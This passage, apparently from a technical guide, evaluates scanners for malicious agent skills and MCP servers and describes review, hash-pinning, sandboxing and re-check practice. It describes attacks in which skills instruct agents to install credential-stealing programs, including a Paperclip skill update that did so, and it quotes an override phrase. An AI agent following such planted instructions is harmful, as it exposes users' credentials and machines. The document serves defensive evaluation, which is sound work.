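| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 229 |
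| SkillScan | 14.5% | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 |

The three scanners with the highest recall all use a language model. They also flag many benign skills, because ordinary skills install programs, run commands and ask for access keys too. VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, flags fewer benign skills but misses more malicious ones. Skill Security Scan flagged 21% of the benign skills but only 9% of the malicious ones, so on this benchmark an alert from it was evidence that the skill was benign.

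VirusTotal raised only four false alarms partly because of how the researchers chose the benign skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Matters* that ClawHub uses VirusTotal in its screening. A benign skill that VirusTotal wrongly flagged was therefore less likely to get into the benign set, so VirusTotal's false-positive rate may be higher elsewhere.

### A different test set, a different ranking

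The ranking changes if only the 703 skills collected in the wild count:

| Scanner | Recall on all malicious skills | Recall on wild skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

The wild skills are much alike. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.6% deliver malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware, but the published percentages imply that it caught only about 13 of the other 94. Its high score therefore shows that antivirus engines recognise one kind of attack, which dominated the sample.

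Guo and colleagues describe VirusTotal as one of the two leaders on wild skills. But their breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's full mode caught at least 92%, which would put VirusTotal third at best, though still well above ninth.

Many of the wild skills are also copies. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed skills with identical files, which left 193 of the 703. A scanner that recognises one heavily copied skill is counted as correct on every copy, so the 703 results provide much less information than 703 independent results would.

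Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Skill Vetter running on the language model Qwen3.6 did best overall, with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate. Changing the language model could greatly change a scanner's results. On one set of wild skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

Across three runs on that set, AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills, although its F1 varied far less. Errors on different skills can cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a reviewer who scans one skill once.

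A checker's false-positive rate can vary widely between studies, so a single published figure can be a poor guide. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, wrongly flagged 37% of the benign skills in *MalSkillBench*, at most 18% in tests by Yang and colleagues, and 67% in tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, who used a small model with 8 billion parameters. The studies used different language models and different benign skills, so the figures don't show which difference mattered more.

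### Package scanners and prompt-injection detectors on skills

A skill contains code and instructions, so a reviewer might hope to reuse scanners built for software packages and detectors built for prompt injection, which means text written to take control of a language model. Guo and colleagues tested this directly with five package scanners and six prompt-injection detectors. Eight of the 11 were:

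| Tool | Built for | Recall | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | Prompt injection | 100.0% | 4,000 |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection | 99.7% | 3,979 |
| SAP | Packages | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| OSSGadget | Packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| Bandit4Mal | Packages | 36.2% | 242 |
| GuardDog | Packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| MalGuard | Packages | 15.1% | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt injection | 12.9% | 6 |

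Attention Tracker flagged every skill, so its 100% recall doesn't help a reviewer distinguish malicious skills from benign ones. DataSentinel was hardly better, since it flagged 99.5% of the benign skills. By contrast, GuardDog and MalGuard seldom raised a false alarm but missed about 85% of the malicious skills.

The researchers also tried pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector. If a skill is flagged when either tool flags it, the pair produces the false alarms of both. Under this rule, SAP with DataSentinel caught every malicious skill but also flagged essentially every benign one. If both tools must flag a skill, the pair misses any malicious skill that either tool misses. The pairs that eliminated almost all false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

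Adding such a pair to a good skill scanner didn't help much either. The best combination for AI-Infra-Guard raised its F1 from 85.6% to 85.9%, and the best one for Sentry's full mode left its F1 practically unchanged.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to what the tools examine. Suppose a skill that summarises videos tells the agent to install a helper program first. Whether this is an attack depends on whether summarising videos requires that program. A package scanner checks for suspicious code and a prompt-injection detector checks for manipulative wording. Neither checks whether the program is needed, so combining their results can't show whether the instruction is an attack.

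They conclude that the problem is structural and not a matter of tuning. Their test only partly supports this, because they used the tools as published, without retraining them on skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple text classifiers on skills merged from several public sources. The strongest classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources. When the test skills came from sources not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Most of those false alarms came from a single source, so the figure could change a lot with different sources. Retraining therefore seems to help, but the classifier partly learns what each source's skills look like.

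### What a low base rate does to precision

Half the skills in *MalSkillBench* are malicious, which makes every scanner's precision look better than it would be in a registry. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Take 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. That means 100 malicious and 9,900 benign skills. Sentry's full mode has r = 0.984 and f = 937/4,000 ≈ 0.234, while VirusTotal has r = 0.216 and f = 4/4,000 = 0.001:

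| | Sentry, full mode | VirusTotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills caught | 98 | 22 |
| False alarms | 2,319 | 10 |
| Precision | 4% | 69% |
| Malicious skills among those passed | 2 of 7,583 | 78 of 9,968 |

On the benchmark, the same two scanners had a precision of 80.5% and 99.5%.

The last row gives the chance that a skill is malicious after a scanner passes it. That chance is roughly 1 in 4,700 for Sentry's scanner but still about 1 in 127 for VirusTotal, compared with 1 in 100 before any scan. However, Sentry's scanner flags 2,417 skills, which would take a person about 200 hours to review at five minutes each. A company that installs 20 skills a year would have only about five to review, so it can easily use the stricter scanner.

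VirusTotal's 69% precision is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from one to ten in 4,000, which would put precision between 46% and 89%. Precision also depends on which attacks are in circulation. If all the malicious skills resembled the wild ones in the benchmark, VirusTotal would catch 88 of the 100 and its precision would be about 90%.

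The real base rate may well be lower than 1%. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of their collection as malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's automated review labelled 206 of 67,453 skills, or 0.3%, as malicious. At a base rate of 0.16%, precision would fall to 0.7% for Sentry's full mode and 26% for VirusTotal.

Registries' own warnings suggest that false alarms on this scale are common. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the scanners on three marketplaces flagged 6.0%, 23.0% and 46.8% of the skills. They took 2,887 flagged pairs of a skill and the code repository containing it, and compared each skill with the rest of its repository. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This doesn't prove that the others were harmless, because an attacker who controls a whole repository can make the rest of it consistent with the skill.

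### Correcting for an uneven sample

Measured recall can be too high because of how researchers picked the components they labelled. DCIChecker's recall is 97.5% in the sample that Shi and colleagues labelled, but about 83% when corrected to represent the whole collection. Each labelled tool that the checker had passed represents about 76 tools in the collection, while each one it had flagged represents fewer than ten, so a miss counts for much more than a correct alarm. One more or one fewer miss in the sample would change the corrected figure by about three percentage points. Labelling more of the tools that the checker passed would reduce this uncertainty most. If the researchers had labelled 1,000 of them and found misses at the same rate, the plausible range would narrow to about 77% to 88%.

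This matters even more when bad components are rare. The static screening by Liu and colleagues left 94,093 skills unflagged. For a test set, two researchers read and ran a random sample of these until they had 150 that both considered benign, replacing 12 on which they disagreed. Even if they had found no malicious skill, 150 clean results would only exclude a malicious rate above about 2%, by the 3/n rule. Nearly 1,900 of the unflagged skills could still be malicious, 12 times the number they confirmed.

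### False alarms in practice

People who have run scanners on their own skills report similar problems. Their tests were small and informal, and the ones whose details are known all used rules without a language model.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings rated high or critical and judged none malicious. Seven pointed to something real, such as an old skill that read a credentials file directly, and 269 were false alarms. Some of the flagged skills quoted "ignore previous instructions" only to warn the agent against obeying it. Used as a gate, the scanner would have blocked 41 of the 107.

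getcommit.dev's *NVIDIA SkillSpector and the Runtime Trust Gap* reports that 8 of 11 high-severity findings on 30 working skills were false positives. ramimac.me compared the skills that several scanners had ranked as most suspicious. None turned out to be malicious: 31 results described something real but harmless, and nine were wrong.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led to false alarms to identify the causes. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings. For example, one scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent an access key to the service that had issued it. Such services normally identify their customers this way.

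When scanners that used a language model missed a malicious skill, they had often detected the malicious content but passed the skill anyway. This happened in 151 of Skill Vetter's 177 misses, for example because the harmful step was an instruction and the skill contained no code to carry it out. Alfred and Bob saw something similar when they planted ten malicious skills of their own. SkillSpector's default verdict would have passed four of them, but blocking every skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine. Reviewers should therefore read a scanner's findings as well as its verdict.

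Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues added instructions to Skill Vetter that addressed the causes of error they had found, then tested it on 300 new skills from *MalSkillBench*. With GPT-5.4 as the model, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9 out of 150, and misses from 11 to 6. F1 improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

### Questions to ask about a claimed accuracy

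The first thing to find out is who labelled the components and how. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that two detectors in Snyk's scanner fired on all 76 of their confirmed malicious skills. But they found those skills by manually confirming what the scans flagged, so the 76 could not include any skill the scanner missed. On *MalSkillBench*, where other people supplied the labels, Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% of the malicious skills.

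Careful human labels can also be disputed. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They considered 34 benign and the rest risky or of unclear intent. A second scanner wouldn't settle such cases, because scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the ClawHub skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one.

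The choice of benign components matters just as much. Liu and colleagues drew all 150 benign skills in their test set from skills that their static rules had not flagged, which leaves out the harmless skills most likely to cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues left the benign half of *MalSkillBench* out of their main collection because they considered the evidence for its labels too weak. A useful benign set includes skills that legitimately handle passwords, install software and run commands.

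Precision and F1 depend on the share of bad components in the test, so a reviewer needs to know that share to interpret them. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful, because anyone can put them into the formula above with their own base rate. Recall alone does not show that a checker is accurate. Attention Tracker reached 100% recall, but a checker that flagged every component would too.

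Finally, the reviewer should ask how old the samples are and whether the checker's makers could have seen them. Guo and colleagues found their wild skills by starting from public security reports. Antivirus companies had access to the same reports and probably added signatures for some of that malware before the test, so VirusTotal might do worse on a newly uploaded skill. Measured error rates can also go out of date quickly. The package classifier lost about a quarter of its recall on uploads a year newer than its training data. The fairest test uses components published after the checker's rules and training data were fixed.

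## Approving a component and checking it again

Once a reviewer knows how a component differs from its declaration, and how far to trust the checker that found the difference, someone has to decide whether people may install it. The choice is wider than yes or no:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The declaration covers what the component does, and its purpose explains its access | A weather app that uses the location only for forecasts |
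| Ask the author to correct the declaration | The behaviour is acceptable but the text is wrong or incomplete | A note-taking skill that promises to compress old files and never does |
| Restrict | The component is useful but has more access than its job needs | A skill that needs only `git diff` but pre-approves every Git command |
| Investigate | The evidence doesn't show what a behaviour is for | A backup script that sends settings to an unknown address |
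| Reject | The component acts against the user, or the author can't explain a serious finding | A calculator that gives an outsider control of the machine |

A reviewer can combine these, for example by restricting a component until its author corrects the description. Correcting the description is not enough if the behaviour is unacceptable. For example, a weather tool doesn't need the user's whole conversation history, even if its author openly discloses that request in the description.

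A component can also be powerful without being suspicious, so it helps to record the two separately. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub uses a risk level to describe how much authority a release has and an audit status to show users how to react. A skill that publishes posts might have a medium risk level and the status "Review" only because it can act through the user's account.

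### Reviewer hours for a registry of 50,000

Wu and colleagues sorted the OpenClaw skills into tiers, using the deviations BIV found and its automatic intent labels. Skills whose deviations form a multi-stage attack, such as stealing credentials and then sending them out, go to security review. Skills with a single malicious step or a merely suspicious one go to contextual review, which presumably means judging the behaviour against the skill's purpose. Most of the others need only a better description.

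The table applies their percentages to a registry of 50,000 components. The minutes are assumptions. The security review figure is based on *You've Changed*, for which Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) took about two months to compare versions of 200 browser extensions by hand, or roughly 100 minutes per extension for one person working full time. The other two figures are guesses.

| Tier | Share | Components | Minutes each | Hours |
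| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security review | 5.0% | 2,500 | 100 | 4,167 |
| Contextual review | 16.8% | 8,400 | 15 | 2,100 |
| Documentation fix | 57.9% | 28,950 | 2 | 965 |
| No action | 20.3% | 10,150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 50,000 | – | 7,232 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, this would take four or five people a year. If a security review took only 30 minutes, the total would fall to about 4,300 hours. A 30-minute review may be realistic for many skills, because 70.5% of top-tier skills fit at least one of two patterns: stealing data and sending it out, or hijacking the agent and then sending data out.

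The middle tier needs attention too. The classifier labelled 4,397 skills malicious, but only 2,294 had a multi-stage attack, so the other 2,103 would get only a contextual review. Wu and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different capabilities. Their classifier attributed 56% of undeclared credential capabilities to adversarial intent, but only 10% of undeclared file capabilities. Since these labels are unchecked, a registry should use the tiers to decide what to review first, not what to reject.

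### Why approval covers only one version

On 5 July 2026, copies of a family of skills for the AI tool Paperclip appeared on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. A reviewer who checked them that day would have found nothing wrong, because the files were identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July, the attacker added installation instructions that led agents to run a credential-stealing program, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026).

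The skills were on the registry's trending list that day and again later in July. By 2 August, the family's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. One user can account for many installs, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. But anyone who had already installed them must remove them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

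The new instructions were in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Someone who reread only each skill's main file could have missed them, as could a tester who never asked for an installation. The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside researchers reported both within two hours, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after the change.

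Malwarebytes' *"Sleeper" browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) describes five extensions that behaved normally for years, some with a "Featured" or "Verified" label, before an update turned them into spyware. The original developer may not be responsible for such a change. Pantelaios and colleagues describe attackers who broke into a developer's account, and developers who sold an extension along with its users. A change of owner is therefore a reason to check a component again, even if its files haven't changed.

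### Pinning the approved files

The reviewer records a cryptographic hash of every approved file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. This is called pinning. A hash identifies a file reliably because nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, whereas a publisher may be able to change the files behind a version number. Pinning the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept out the instructions added on 11 July.

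The hashes have to cover everything the component uses. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks published by the software security organisation OWASP, includes "update drift" and recommends also pinning the packages a skill depends on. If a skill accepts version 2.25 "or later" of a package, the installer can fetch a release nobody has reviewed. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly.

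MCP servers are harder to pin to an approved version. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool hasn't changed since the user authorised it. Users can pin a local server's package. For a remote server, a client can store hashes of the tools' descriptions and schemas, but these hashes stay the same if the publisher changes only the code. Approval also doesn't cover content that a component fetches after the review.

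### Comparing the new version with the old one

Reviewing every new version from scratch would take a registry of 50,000 another 6,700 hours a year. Pantelaios and colleagues saw about 450 new or updated extensions a day in a Chrome store of roughly 177,000, and more than 90% were updates. At that rate, the registry would receive about 46,500 new versions a year. The estimate assumes that each review takes the average time in the table, just under nine minutes.

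Comparing versions can show which updates need the most attention. Pantelaios and colleagues collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 extensions and looked for updates that resembled known attacks:

1. They found extensions whose good ratings suddenly turned bad, with comments containing words such as "malware" or "hijack".
2. They compared the versions from before and after the complaints by hand, and confirmed 45 malicious extensions.
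3. A program listed which of 55 sensitive functions appeared in the code that each update added.
4. The program grouped updates whose lists differed by no more than three functions. The researchers then examined the groups that contained a known malicious update.

This led them to another 143 malicious extensions, of which 64 were still in the store, with about 2.5 million users. Malicious versions had stayed online for 99 days on average. The method can miss a new kind of attack, because it needs a known example to match. It also has nothing to compare when an extension has only one version, as 57% did. Similar updates are often harmless. For example, 733 groups formed only because their extensions had added the same popular code library.

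A reviewer of a single component can compare its old and new versions directly to find the behaviours that the update added. The comparison should include addresses and file names as well as general capabilities, because on 30 July the Paperclip attacker switched part of the code to a different server address.

A repeat check of a skill should include every changed sentence, since the agent may act on it. A skill's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same, if the user switches the agent to another language model. For a trained model, a reviewer who compares versions learns only that some numbers have changed, and so has to repeat the tests for hidden behaviour.

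### Making the declaration binding

A sandbox can enforce a declaration by allowing only the files and hosts it lists. Let E be the set of effects that the sandbox allows. Whatever the code attempts, only the effects in A ∩ E can happen. If everything in E is also in D, then

(A ∩ E) − D = ∅

and no undeclared effect of the kinds the sandbox controls can occur. Suppose the sandbox lets the weather tool contact its weather service and nothing else. The tool then can't write its usage history or send its analytics event, even if every checker missed both.

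An incomplete list will block legitimate work as well. In the worst case that Bühler and colleagues considered, their generator produced about three-quarters of an MCP server's manifest correctly. Their enforcement program can ask the user to approve environment variables missing from the manifest, then add them. That keeps servers working, but a user who agrees to every request gradually removes the limit. An organisation should treat each addition as a change to the approved declaration.

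Some permissions are too broad to limit much. Bühler and colleagues found servers that need permission to run shell commands because they control a connected phone through a command-line tool. That permission allows almost anything unless the sandbox applies the same limits to every program the server starts. Limits on files and hosts also don't control what a tool does within an online service it can reach. A tool allowed to contact a calendar service can delete appointments as well as read them, unless the service has its own controls. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* argues that the sensitive operations of MCP tools vary too much for any single permission system to govern them all.

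The weather tool could also send private data to its permitted host by adding it to forecast requests. A sandbox can't detect a slanted answer, such as a false forecast. If the tool's reply leads the agent to do something harmful with another tool, the limits on the weather tool don't apply, so the agent needs its own limits.

### What registries check in late 2026

Of the services described here, ClawHub comes closest to checking behaviour against declarations. It audits each release's instructions, files, declared permissions and installation steps. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the main question is "coherence", or whether all of these match what users would reasonably expect. The audit combines SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. Users can also report misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions.

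Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the registry's search results and leaderboard leave out skills flagged as malicious. People who go directly to a flagged skill see a warning before they install it.

Companies can run their own checks as well. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a service for its Enterprise customers that scans third-party skills when someone uploads or edits them. An administrator can override a warning or block, but only for that version, and the service scans each new version. It doesn't scan MCP servers or skills the company already had. It looks for malicious content, so a harmless skill with a wrong description should pass.

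The official MCP Registry checks much less. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers must prove that they own the name they publish under, but the registry relies on others to scan the code. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware and spam, including servers whose descriptions are full of marketing text unrelated to what the code does, but an ordinary mismatch between description and code isn't among its grounds for removal.

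According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a model's repository for malware each time the repository changes. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The site also uses outside scanners, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* presents as protection against model files that run code. These scans don't test the weights for backdoors.

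False alarms are common, so authors need a way to challenge them. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone using their method offer one. OpenClaw's *API and trust* says owners on ClawHub can request a new scan and may be able to appeal by explaining what they changed or why the flag is wrong. If a scan blocks a version as malicious, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* advises the author to download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version.

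Authors whose skills fail Anthropic's scan must edit them before trying again, because an unchanged skill gets the same result. The MCP Registry takes appeals as public issues on GitHub. Hugging Face advises owners to delete a flagged file, after which the repository appears safe again. According to ConductAtlas' *hugging face content policy*, users can complain about Hugging Face's moderation decisions by email.

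### A complete record for the weather tool

A good record lets someone else see what the reviewer approved and why. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a typical public record, listing the skill's version, the date, the verdict, the scanner's confidence, the language model the scanner used, a summary and advice. A reviewer should add the hashes, the limits and the conditions for checking again.

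The record below is for the weather tool that Shi and colleagues described. The tool's four behaviours come from their study, and the other details are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Component | Weather tool 1.4.2, a local MCP server |
| Pinned files | SHA-256 hashes of the server's files and of every package it uses |
| Declaration (D) | Return the weather for a city |
| Behaviour (A) | Return the weather for a city, store the city, update the user profile, send an analytics event |
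| A − D | Store the city, update the user profile, send an analytics event |
| D − A | ∅ |
| Test run | 20 queries in a sandbox with fake credentials. The tool wrote to two local files, contacted the weather service and an analytics company, and left the credentials alone |
| Data sent out | The city, to both companies |
| Still unknown | What the companies do with the data; effects that occur in fewer than about 14% of such queries; hidden triggers |
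| Assessment | Undeclared record-keeping, probably due to an outdated description; no sign of theft |
| Decision | Restrict, and ask the author to correct the declaration |
| Limits | May contact only the weather service; may not write files; may read only its own access key |
| Test with limits | 20 queries returned forecasts; the three undeclared steps failed without stopping the tool |
| Approval | Reviewer's name and date |
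| Check again | If any file, tool description or schema changes; if the publisher changes; if the tool tries to contact another host; if someone reports a security problem; otherwise after six months |

The 14% comes from solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 rather than from the 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for so few tests. The second test run matters because some programs stop working when they can't write a file. If this one had stopped working, the reviewer would have needed to allow the history file or wait for the author to fix the code.

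Suppose the author then releases version 1.5.0. The new description mentions the history, and the new code no longer updates the profile or sends analytics, but it downloads a map from another company:

- D₂ = {return the weather for a city, store the city}
- A₂ = {return the weather for a city, store the city, download a map}
- A₂ − A₁ = {download a map}
- A₂ − D₂ = {download a map}

The hashes no longer match, so the installer keeps version 1.4.2 until someone has reviewed version 1.5.0. The reviewer can now allow the tool to write its history file, because the description tells users about it. Downloading the map would reveal to the map company which city the user asked about, and the description doesn't mention the download. The reviewer therefore approves version 1.5.0 with the map company's host still blocked, and asks the author to declare the download.
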